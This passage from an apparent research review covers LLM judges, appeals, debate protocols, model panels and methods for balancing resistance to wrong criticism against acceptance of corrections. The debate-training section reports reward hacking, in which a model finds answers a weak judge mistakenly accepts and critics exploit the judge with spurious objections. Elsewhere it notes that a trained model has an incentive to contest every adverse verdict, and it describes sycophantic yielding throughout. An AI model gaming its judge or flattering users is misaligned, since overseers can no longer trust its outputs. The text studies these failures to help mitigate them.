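An operator who never lets a verdict be changed keeps every error the judge makes and loses a source of information about those errors. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), which is about content moderation, points out that the decision to appeal comes from outside the system that measures its own accuracy. The people who appeal are not typical, so their success rate is a poor estimate of how often the system errs. But the platform admits an error each time an appeal succeeds, so it has made at least as many errors as there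 are successful appeals. This holds only if the reviewer reverses nothing but real errors. If a judge gives up nearly half of its correct verdicts when challenged, the number of reversals can exceed the number of errors.

Whether appeals improve accuracy depends mainly on which verdicts people contest. The next table applies the average rates from Kim and Khashabi to 100 verdicts, 80 of which are correct. In the last column, the losing side contests 8 of the correct verdicts and 12 of the wrong ones.

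| Procedure | Right verdicts if every verdict is contested | Right verdicts if 20 are contested, 12 of them wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Appeal as a reply to the judge | 57 | 84 |
| Both arguments side by side | 66 | 84 |

Under either procedure, appeals have to be selective to help, because indiscriminate ones greatly reduce accuracy. At the reversal rates in Dutta and Moharir's first test, appeals raise accuracy only if more than about 45% of them are against wrong verdicts. People may appeal selectively if appealing takes time or money. A model in training that earns reward from the judge's verdict has an incentive to contest every verdict that goes against it, so allowing it to appeal would be much riskier.

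Appeals can also push all verdicts in one direction, because only one side makes them. In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) had an open model from OpenAI review papers submitted to a machine learning conference and compared its recommendations with the conference's decisions. In some conditions, the reviewer also read a rebuttal that a model had written for the authors. Reading it lowered the reviewer's F1 score, which combines two kinds of error, by 5 to 10 points.

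The paper reports two rates as error rates, but they fit its other results only if they are rates of correct decisions. If so, rebuttals made one version of the reviewer more lenient towards good and bad papers alike. It accepted 88% of the papers the conference had accepted, up from 76%, but rejected only 44.5% of those the conference had rejected, down from 68%.

### Sending appeals to a fresh judge

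A compromise is to allow appeals but send them to a new judge. This judge is given the question and both arguments together, without the first verdict, so it has no verdict of its own to defend and neither argument is presented as an objection to something it said.

None of these studies tested this as an appeals procedure. Dutta and Moharir list independent adjudication among the safeguards they did not test. Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side condition comes closest, but their models were choosing between their own answer and a rival's, not reviewing another judge's decision. They advise users who want to correct a model to open a new session and present the disagreement as an evaluation.

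If the same rates held for appeals, sending an appeal to a fresh judge would work better than replying to the original judge as long as fewer than about 57% of appeals were justified. Above that, the original judge would do better because it changes its verdict more often. A platform with very careful appellants might therefore lose some valid corrections by switching to a fresh judge.

Asking the first judge to check its own work is no substitute. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), models reviewed their own first judgements. Nearly every combination of model and prompt did worse after the review, though the loss was very small for GPT-4o and two other commercial models.

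The operator also has to decide what the fresh judge may read. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six judges rate identical answers with and without the discussion that had preceded them. Seeing the discussion raised some judges' ratings and lowered others'. The researchers compare this with clinical trials, where the people who assess patients often don't know which treatment each patient received. For an appeal, this suggests showing the fresh judge the arguments about the answer but not the earlier verdict or how many people disagreed with it.

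Even a strong fresh judge may not settle a hard case. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), GPT-5.5 ruled on 40 proofs that human graders and a panel of cheaper models had marked differently. It was not told who had given which mark, and it agreed with the humans only slightly more often than with the panel. Its decisions often depended on standards, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. An operator can settle such questions in advance with a more precise marking rule, which would also help the first judge.

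## Using a model to judge a debate

In a debate, the judge reads both sides' arguments before ruling, whereas an appeal presents the losing side's argument afterwards. This should remove some of the pressure on the judge, because neither argument is an objection to its ruling. But the judge may already lean towards one answer, and one side usually has the last word.

### The protocol and its baseline

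In most debate experiments, two copies of a strong model defend opposing answers for a fixed number of turns, and a person or a weaker model then picks an answer. Researchers choose a weak judge to stand in for a future overseer who must judge the work of a more capable system.

The turns can be simultaneous or sequential. In a simultaneous debate, both sides write each round's argument after seeing only the earlier rounds, and the researcher can print the two arguments in either order. In a sequential debate, the second debater reads the first one's argument before writing its own. The second debater therefore gets an extra chance to attack, and the first can't answer its final speech.

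Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can often ask it questions. The researcher usually assigns the answer so that the adviser argues for the wrong one half the time. A judge who knows this should learn only from the adviser's reasons, not from which side it takes. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses its own answer, which makes the baseline harder for debate to beat because the adviser never has to defend an answer it would not have given.

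### A stated view and the last word

Suppose a judge must decide whether Rome or New York is farther north, and says Rome before the debate begins. The debater for New York is then objecting to the judge's answer. A judge with own-answer bias would give that debater's arguments too little weight, while a judge that overweights objections would give too much weight to the argument that New York has colder winters. A judge that hasn't stated a view has no answer of its own to favor, but it may treat the final speech as an objection to everything before it.

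In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In sequential debates, the judge significantly favoured the second debater in all but one pairing of models.

This result is consistent with the judge overweighting a late objection but doesn't establish it. The second debater could tailor each speech to the one before, so it may have argued better. Order alone probably matters less, since swapping two fixed arguments changed few verdicts in *Jagged Judges*. The questions also had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the advantage made verdicts worse.

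The judge's own leaning also seems to have affected its verdicts. Across repeated sequential debates on the same question, the judge picked the same side about 86% of the time, even though the debaters changed.

### One adviser or two

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recorded the answers of 68 people before and after debate or consultancy. Half of them held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. They judged factual claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the adviser in consultancy and both sides in debate, and it could cite reference sources. The table converts the results of 448 sessions of each kind into the rates used in earlier sections.

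| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 61.4% | 63.2% |
| Right answers abandoned | 31% | 15% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 46% | 45% |
| Right after | 60.0% | 70.1% |

Debate halved the rate of harmful revisions and left the rate of beneficial ones almost unchanged. Few of the methods in earlier sections had this effect, since most made a model less likely to change any answer, right or wrong.

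The consultancy sessions suggest that a second debater helps because it can reply to bad objections. When the adviser disagreed with a judge who was wrong, the judge switched to the right answer 75% of the time. When it disagreed with a judge who was right, the judge gave up the right answer 51% of the time. Overall, judges changed their answer in about 60% of the sessions where the adviser disagreed, compared with 14% where it agreed, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently triggered resistance.

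Debate helped the judges with the lowest initial confidence most. Those who started at 40 or less out of 100 abandoned 41% of their correct answers after consultancy but only 12% after debate.

These figures directly measure sensitivity to objections, but only in people. GPT-4o-based debates also helped model judges reach a similar final accuracy. They scored 69.8% without special instructions and 78.5% when playing a person with a given background and beliefs. Final accuracy doesn't show whether those judges handled objections the way people did.

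### People and models as judges

In 2026, Carro and colleagues gave people and models the same before-and-after test. They wrote 100 pairs of opposed statements about ten developments in science and technology, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in simultaneous debates. Each side gave three speeches of up to 100 words each. The study collected 507 judgments from people and more than 75,000 from models, across several versions of the protocol.

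The table shows accuracy before and after a single judge read a debate. The models in it received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Gemma ended slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

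In the study *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate misled Sonnet 4 and people at about the same rate, though the title could suggest that models are misled more easily. The counts behind the averages show this. Of the 92 people who judged a debate, 38 were right at first, and four of them changed to the wrong answer. Sonnet 4 was right at first in 162 of 190 cases and changed to the wrong answer in 17 of those. Both abandoned about 10.5% of their right answers.

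People and Sonnet 4 differed more in how often they corrected wrong answers. People corrected 19 of 54 (35%), and Sonnet 4 corrected five of 28 (18%). But most of the difference in the final result comes from each judge's starting accuracy. With the human rates, a judge that started at Sonnet 4's 85.3% would lose about four points. With Sonnet 4's rates, a judge that started at the human 41.3% would gain about six.

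These estimates are rough because they rest on very few changes and the questions Sonnet 4 first got wrong were probably the hardest. Still, an operator should measure a judge's accuracy without a debate before adding one, because a strong judge, like a strong author, starts with more right answers that it could change to wrong ones. Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks.

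### Judges who start with a false belief

The models made too few mistakes for Carro and colleagues to observe many corrections, so the researchers also told model judges what to believe. They gave half the judges a true general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft exist, and the other half a false one. The debates were then about more specific claims.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate moved both groups of judges slightly further towards their assigned beliefs. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges assigned a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those assigned a false one. This looks like own-answer bias, with each judge favouring the view it had already stated.

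But the changes in their answers suggest that the judges were following the belief in their instructions rather than protecting the answers they had already given. Before the debate, judges given a false belief still chose the right specific answer in 26 of 198 cases, and they abandoned 23 of those answers afterwards. Judges given a true belief started with 17 wrong answers and corrected 12. Judges that protected their stated answers would have kept more of them. The instructions also told the judges to revise the belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and it may be hard for a model to do both.

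With a single adviser, the same judges moved the other way. Accuracy fell from 92% to 75% among judges assigned a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% among those assigned a false one. Judges with a true belief abandoned 22% of their right answers, and those with a false belief corrected 20% of their wrong ones. A single unopposed adviser could evidently pull judges away from their assigned beliefs, about as often towards the truth as away from it. This is consistent with judges overweighting objections, although no condition measured how far each argument should have moved them.

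Gemini 2.5 Pro responded differently from Sonnet 4. Gemini judges with a false belief improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after a debate.

### Panels of judges

The closest test of asymmetric sensitivity in model judges used panels of three or seven. The judges read a debate and gave a verdict, then discussed it for three rounds and answered again. Carro and colleagues assigned the judges' beliefs so that each panel had the smallest possible majority, which was right in some panels and wrong in others. At each panel size, a judge in the minority therefore faced the same number of opponents whether it was right or wrong.

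The table shows how often judges in the minority switched to the majority's view. The uniform panels used only Claude Sonnet 4, and the diverse ones mixed five models.

| Panel | Right judge adopts the wrong answer | Wrong judge adopts the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three judges, uniform | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven judges, uniform | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, diverse | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, diverse | 11.1% | 27.8% |

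In the uniform panels, judges who were right changed their minds more often than judges who were wrong, even though they reported slightly higher confidence (81.5 against 78.7 out of 100). This is direct evidence of an asymmetry, but it isn't strong. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for confidence. They also note that the judges with a false belief may have committed to it more firmly, despite receiving the same kind of instructions.

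Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern, clearly with seven judges and less certainly with three. Discussion also raised the accuracy of the seven-judge diverse panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The diverse judges differed in both demographic persona and underlying model, so an operator can't tell from this experiment which difference is worth copying.

Forcing agreement did the most damage. When a uniform panel of three had to reach a consensus, minority judges switched 54% of the time, compared with 25% without that requirement, and the group's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

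Discussion didn't make the human groups more accurate either. Their accuracy stayed at about 62% to 63%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When the researchers instead combined the separate verdicts of three people, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave 65.3%. For models, neither kind of voting produced a significant gain, but collecting verdicts separately at least avoids the losses that occur when judges persuade each other.

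### Debate among equals

In some pipelines, "debate" means a discussion without a judge. Several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, and the most common final answer becomes the result. Every participant is both an author and a reviewer, so the two biases directly affect the answer.

Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, ran 6,925 debates on multiple-choice questions, each with three copies of one model. They call it a collapse when the majority answer goes from right to wrong, and a correction when it goes from wrong to right. These are the group equivalents of harmful and beneficial revisions.

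How often a model changed its answers predicted little about how often its panels lost a correct majority. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B revised about equally often, but Llama's panels lost 8.5% of their correct majorities and Sonnet's lost 2.2%. The net change in accuracy was no better a guide, because corrections can offset losses. Over 200 questions, a GLM-4.6 panel's accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.5%, although it lost six correct majorities, because it also made five corrections.

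Li and colleagues replayed 6,525 of the debates under a rule that kept every initial majority and skipped the discussion. The rule prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections, and accuracy was 8.5 points lower than with discussion. An operator who counted only collapses might adopt this rule because they would miss the lost corrections. A narrower rule, which restored the initial majority only if the majority changed in the first round, did better on a separate set of 1,255 debates in which collapses were common. It prevented 74 collapses and lost 56 corrections. More than half of all collapses in the main set began in the first round, but so did many useful changes.

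The researchers also ran a close to matched control, in which each copy received the same prompt to revise but saw only its own previous answer. Across 12 settings, this private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than discussion when a tied vote counted as wrong. When ties received the expected credit for choosing randomly between the tied answers, private revision ranged from 1.6 points less accurate than discussion to 0.4 points more accurate. Much of the benefit of discussion therefore came from breaking ties, and the content of the other copies' arguments may have added little.

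Raising gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to medium reduced the share of right majorities it lost from 3.1% to 2.2% and the share of wrong majorities it corrected from 16.0% to 12.2%. Its first answers also improved, so the remaining errors were fewer and probably harder to correct.

### A judge that checks the critic

A debate can also have unequal roles. One model proposes an answer, a critic says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared this kind of debate with open consultancy on programming problems and on abstract puzzles about coloured grids. Nobody had to defend an assigned side, so the critic was free to agree with the proposer.

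They measured the judge by macro-F1, which averages its performance on right and wrong answers so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often the judge worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what the participants said. The table gives the gain from debate and the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done so.

| Debater and judge | Gain in macro-F1, in points | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
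|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge kept checking for itself. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the other two pairings, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic to read. The experiment can't show which condition matters more, because there were only five pairings and the two conditions held or failed together. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe the requirement more simply, as a minimum level of capability in the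 judge.

In the successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected barely changed. A judge that overweights objections should reject more right answers too, but these judges received few false objections. The critics seldom invented faults, and their mistakes were mostly failures to object to a wrong answer. The steady rate of false rejections is therefore weak evidence against overweighting.

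The judges' scores also ended within three points of their critics' scores. A judge that deferred to its critic would match the critic's score, while one that tested each claim well could reject some of the critic's mistakes and score higher. The transcript reviews suggest that the judges did check claims, but the rates in the table cover only correct verdicts, so they leave out the cases where a critic misled the judge. An operator who wants to know how a judge handles false critiques could plant some.

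Further argument after the first critique made almost no difference. The judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. For judging a single answer, one independent critique is therefore nearly as good as a full debate and takes less computation.

### Training debaters against a judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, and training demands more of a judge than a one-off verdict does. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model judge's verdicts are the reward. The model being trained gradually finds answers that the judge mistakenly accepts, which is called reward hacking.

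In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic prevents this. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution. In debate, the same model also played a critic, and the judge read the critique before voting. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

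In the baseline, the judge's approval kept rising while the accuracy of the solutions peaked and then fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%, slightly above the baseline's peak of 72.6%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result. The steadier accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training the baseline.

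A gain was possible even with a weak judge. When the researchers made the judge even weaker, reward hacking began sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critique compensated for this. Rebuttals may therefore be more useful in training than in the single verdicts that Elasky and colleagues studied.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a shorter account also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, explain that a developer would keep only the solver's first answer from the debate. Right answers only have to earn more reward than wrong ones, even if the critic is dishonest and the judge's verdicts are inaccurate on average. If harsh critiques led a judge to reject 60% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, its verdicts would be useless for deciding which answers to accept, but a right answer would still earn four times as much reward on average as a wrong one.

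This may explain what happened in a concurrent project that Kenton and colleagues discuss, which trained a Qwen model on easier mathematics problems. The solver's accuracy rose even as the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative styles of argument also shifted human judges' verdicts towards whichever side used them.

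In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, a critic with no word limit won almost every debate. A judge that overweights objections would produce this result, but the researchers attribute it to the judge's preference for long texts, and they did not test the two explanations against each other. They restored the balance between the two roles by penalising critiques longer than a set limit of up to 150 words, but the limit may also keep the critic from explaining a subtle error well enough for a weak judge to recognise it.

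## Reducing the damage without making the model deaf to correction

A model that never changes its answer makes no harmful revisions, but it also gets nothing from its reviewer. A drop in harmful revisions is therefore weak evidence that a repair works. The repair has to prevent more harmful revisions than beneficial ones, so an operator has to measure both.

### Six methods on one line

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured Resistance and Receptivity in 23 open models of 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered a question alone, then saw it again with an answer that four invented AI assistants all gave. Resistance is the share of initially right answers that the model kept when the assistants gave a wrong one. Receptivity is the share of initially wrong answers that the model replaced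 with the right one when the assistants gave it.

The questions came from MMLU, GPQA (hard multiple-choice questions in science) and SimpleQA (short factual questions without options). Before any treatment, average Resistance fell from 74.9% on MMLU to 41.1% on GPQA and 17.8% on SimpleQA, while Receptivity rose from 59.6% to 70.0% and 94.3%. Models followed the assistants more, whether the assistants were right or wrong, when they were less able to verify the answer themselves.

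Hussain and Nielbo then tried six ways of making the models less easily misled, four of them from earlier work. The table gives the results on MMLU. The last column combines the two rates into the odds score used earlier for Qwen and Gemma, where 1 means a model ignores the merits of the criticism.

| Method | What changes | Resistance | Receptivity | Odds score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.9% | 59.6% | 4.4 |
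| Devil's Advocate | One assistant gives a different wrong answer | 76.4% | 55.9% | 4.1 |
| Question Distillation | "Focus only on the question itself" | 80.0% | 53.8% | 4.7 |
| Empowered Persona | The model is a confident expert who does not defer | 79.4% | 50.1% | 3.9 |
| Reflection | Reconsider the question on its merits | 82.8% | 44.3% | 3.8 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | Change only for a specific reason | 79.8% | 48.9% | 3.8 |
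| Reasoning first | Work through the question before answering | 77.5% | 61.8% | 5.6 |

The first five methods require the model to answer immediately. On each set of questions, plotting Resistance against Receptivity puts their results and the untreated model's close to a single downward-sloping line, which accounts for 80% to 90% of the variation in Resistance. Reflection raised Resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points and lowered Receptivity by 15.3. Anchored Reconsideration, which Hussain and Nielbo wrote to avoid favouring either side, still raised Resistance by 4.9 points and lowered Receptivity by 10.7.

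Having the model reason first raised both rates on MMLU, though neither rise was statistically significant. The researchers then divided the 57 subjects into 20 where a model can usually work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, and 37 that depend on recall. In the first group, reasoning raised Resistance by 7.2 points and Receptivity by 9.6, and the odds score rose from 4.1 to 9.3. In the second group, neither rate changed much. On GPQA and SimpleQA, reasoning had an effect like that of the other methods. On GPQA, for example, it raised Resistance by 4.7 points but lowered Receptivity by 10.0. GPQA questions can often be worked out too, but these models got only 36.9% of them right, so their reasoning probably failed on most of them.

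The researchers drew this division after seeing the pattern across the three sets, which weakens the evidence for it. A rater who knew only the written rule sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way, and the difference between the groups appeared in each half of the subjects. These checks make it unlikely that the researchers bent the rule to fit the pattern, but the checks reuse the same models and questions. The estimate for Receptivity is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 19.2 points.

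Two features of the design matter for a critique pipeline. The second prompt did not show the model its first answer, which probably limited own-answer bias, so a pipeline that displays the draft may start from higher Resistance. The assistants in these tests also gave no reasons that the models could examine.

### When firmness pays

Suppose a pipeline produces W wrong objections to right answers and C right objections to wrong ones. At the MMLU rates, adding Reflection saves 0.079 × W right answers and gives up 0.153 × C corrections. If both kinds of revision matter equally, Reflection pays only when

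W / C > 0.153 / 0.079 ≈ 1.9

Reflection therefore helps only when wrong objections to right answers (W) are at least about twice as common as right objections to wrong ones (C). But an operator with a reviewer that bad could also switch it off. With Reflection, the model makes 0.443 × C beneficial revisions and 0.172 × W harmful ones, so the review does more harm than good once W / C passes about 2.6. Reflection is the best choice only when W / C is between about 2 and 2.6.

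With the reviewer from the earlier examples, which objects to 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, an instruction to reflect would be worth adding for an author that is between about 85% and 89% accurate. A less accurate author would do better without the instruction, and a more accurate one would do better without the reviewer.

If a harmful revision does twice as much harm as a beneficial one does good, both limits halve, and the range between them stays just as narrow relative to their size. The limits also depend on the task, and on SimpleQA they are about 0.8 and 1.2.

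### What a check adds

Nothing in the exchange shows whether an assistant that writes "The answer is A" is right or wrong. An instruction can change how much weight the model gives that sentence, but it changes the weight in both cases.

In the earlier Bayes' rule example, an objection should lower the model's confidence from 80% to 63%. An instruction to be firmer might leave it at 75%, whether the first answer was right or wrong. Suppose the model also recalculates, which confirms 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Its confidence should then rise to 89% if the recalculation confirms the answer and fall to 18% if it doesn't. So confidence will mostly rise when the first answer was right and fall when it was wrong.

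The recalculation has to be independent to help this much. If the model repeats its mistakes and so confirms 70% of its wrong answers, a confirmation raises confidence only from 63% to 69%.

An operator could let the model revise its answers and then filter out the harmful revisions. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, points out that a revision is harmful exactly when the first answer was right, so a filter's performance is limited by how accurately it detects right first answers. Hu measured how well signals such as confidence and output scores separated right first answers from wrong ones in six families of open models. The best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A filter that caught about 95% of harmful revisions also blocked most of the beneficial ones. The models' written reasons for changing their answers scored 0.46, no better than guessing.

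The logic is sound, but even a crude filter can raise accuracy if harmful revisions greatly outnumber beneficial ones. Hu's models also saw only how other models had voted, whereas a critique that points to a particular step gives the filter something new to test.

### Training and editing the model

The same tradeoff appears when developers train the model instead of changing the prompt. Ma and colleagues trained four small open models on preferred and rejected replies, using four sets of questions. One version of the training rewarded keeping a right answer when a user insisted on a wrong one. It worked in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but in nine of those 12 the model became less willing to correct a wrong answer after reading evidence. The worst case was Llama 3.1 8B on a fact-checking task, where it gave way to pressure 32.9 percentage points less often but corrected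 its errors 53.7 points less often when shown a reference note. Several of the other losses were only a few points.

The result is a little surprising because the two kinds of message look so different. One is "Are you sure?" and the other contains a paragraph of reference text, so a model could have learned to resist the first and read the second. Training on both goals at once did better, improving both behaviours in nine of the 16 combinations. It failed to improve both in the other seven, three of which involved Qwen3 8B, the model that had yielded least to begin with.

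Shapira and colleagues looked for the cause in two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They collected cases in which a model gave way to a user's unsupported challenge, and estimated which weights (the numbers a model learns in training) contributed most. They then set 1,000 of these weights to zero, about one in ten million. The models' general abilities changed little. When users challenged Llama's right answers to questions that had not been used to select the weights, it gave way in 48.6% of cases, down from 84.7%.

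But the pruned models also responded less to sources described as reliable, although no such source had appeared in the examples used to choose which weights to prune. Both helpful and harmful changes of answer became less common in nearly every condition. The researchers also measured how far a reliable source moved the log-odds of the answer it named. In Llama, pruning cut this movement by 53% when the source corrected an error and by 40% when it contradicted a right answer, which made the model somewhat less selective. In Qwen, the cuts were 25% and 36%, so that model became somewhat more selective.

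The two behaviours depend on partly different weights. When the researchers chose 1,000 weights using only examples of reliable sources, about a third matched the original set, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples. A more careful edit might therefore change one behaviour without the other, but nobody has shown one that does so reliably.

Larger models show the same tradeoff. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the source was described as trustworthy, the rates rose to 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were right, so a buyer who chose Opus 5 for its low sycophancy would also get a model that accepts few corrections. System prompts against sycophancy reduced both sycophancy and the acceptance of corrections.

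An older experiment is the best evidence that training can make a model resist wrong criticism without making it reject valid correction. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* had two small models argue over trivia questions, followed many possible continuations of each argument, and scored each reply by how many right answers it led to. The training data contained equal numbers of cases where a model should hold firm and cases where it should give in. The table shows how often each model ended with the right answer.

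| Model | Should keep its answer, before | After | Should change its answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.3% | 53.0% | 65.6% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 61.7% | 59.2% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.5% | 80.4% | 61.5% | 68.7% |

Both Llama models got better at resisting wrong criticism and at accepting corrections, though the smaller one barely improved at accepting corrections. The 70-billion-parameter model's odds score rose from 1.9 to 9.0. When trained only to resist, the same model accepted 13.7% of corrections.

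The researchers also found that the probabilities the trained 8-billion-parameter model gave to its own answer and to the proposed one predicted with 96% accuracy whether it would switch. The model already had some information about which answer was more plausible, and training taught it to use that information. This qualifies Hussain and Nielbo's account, in which a model can use only its own answer and its peers'. It can also use its own estimate of how plausible its peers' answer is, though prompting apparently fails to make it do so.

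That estimate helps only when the model can recognise the right answer once someone proposes it, as people often can with trivia. The test conversations also came from the same process as the training conversations. Rewards based on whether a revision corrects a wrong answer or replaces a right one, such as ReCrit's, have since led to more of the first and less of the second on science questions, but they need an answer key too.

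### Changes to the pipeline

An operator who can't retrain a model can still change what input it gets and when. In the table, a full pipeline means a reviewer had to decide which answers to reject, the author then revised, and the researchers scored the final answers.

| Change | How far researchers have tested it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Solve afresh before reading the critique | Inferred; a related design in a full pipeline | More computation, and repeated mistakes |
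| Hide or reattribute the draft | Separate steps only, mostly with planted errors | A hidden draft makes the author easier to sway |
| Require a checkable error in place of a verdict | The author's response; a full pipeline only with a database | Misses faults that are hard to pin down |
| Use a reviewer from another model family | One small full pipeline | The author may discount an outsider |
| Keep the first answer unless a check supports the change | Full pipelines in chemistry and mathematics | Errors beyond the check's reach, and errors in the check |

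Hussain and Nielbo recommend that a model derive its answer before it sees its peers' answers. In their experiment, however, the peers' answers were already in the prompt while the model reasoned, and a suggested answer can influence a derivation without appearing in it. Withholding the peers' answers until the model has finished might work better, but they did not test this. Qu and colleagues found that step-by-step prompts reduced both kinds of revision. They suggest having the model look for evidence for and against each option instead, which is also untested.

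*A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026) is the nearest full test. In it, a model uses stored reflections to write a new answer whenever a verifier rejects the old one. This corrected 38.6% of wrong answers and made 4.5% of right ones wrong. A comparison method that refined its answers over four rounds corrected 8.8% and made 14.0% wrong. By the accounting formula, the first method helps any author below about 90% accuracy, and the second helps only authors below about 39%. The stored reflections may account for some of the gap, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of starting over. Each new answer also takes roughly as much computation as the first.

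In the latitude experiment, crediting a visible answer to another model removed the own-answer bias. Work by Tsui and by Chen and colleagues suggests that models flag errors more readily in text not marked as theirs. Hiding the draft or crediting it to another model is safer in the review step than in the revision step, where own-answer bias helps the model resist bad objections.

Chen and colleagues note two limits. Someone has to find the suspect step before the pipeline can relabel it, and this is usually the hard part. Relabelling can also give a false claim more authority than it deserves. In their safety test, the attack rate rose to 70% when a prompt framed the source as trustworthy. They describe the method as a diagnostic tool, and an operator should be wary of using it where outsiders can write into the model's memory or tool results.

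**Requiring a checkable error.** In Chang and Geng's experiment, a causal critique ruined fewer right answers when it left out the verdict. But a reason can persuade a model even if it contains no evidence. When Hussain and Nielbo had the assistants add only that their answer "aligns with the standard interpretation", models gave up 24.9% of their right MMLU answers, compared with 22.8% after the bare answer. Only 14 of the 23 models followed this pattern, and asserting absolute certainty instead lowered the rate to 18.6%. So the pipeline has to test the alleged error, by running the program or redoing the sum, before the author acts on it.

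The program in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* looks up a model's chemical claims in databases, so its critique can include the right value. The model repaired 80% to 97% of its errors when the program flagged them and gave the reference value. For one property, the energy released or absorbed when a material forms, the researchers added a second detector that flagged answers which varied from sample to sample. The share of errors caught rose from 19% to about 95%, but accuracy did not improve. The second detector supplied no reference value and also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers.

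This rule misses faults that have no single location. An essay can mislead through its emphasis even though every sentence in it is true, and a reviewer that may report only checkable errors will let that essay through.

**Changing the reviewer's family.** Tanveer's outside reviewer made 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review. A possible drawback is that models may give less weight to reviewers from another family. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports that 12 open models adopted a wrong answer shared by seven unlabelled peers in 13.3% of cases. The rate fell to 6.9% when labels identified the peers as GPT models and the model as a member of another family. It fell further, to 4.2%, when the labels instead put the model and its peers in different colour groups, "blue" and "green".

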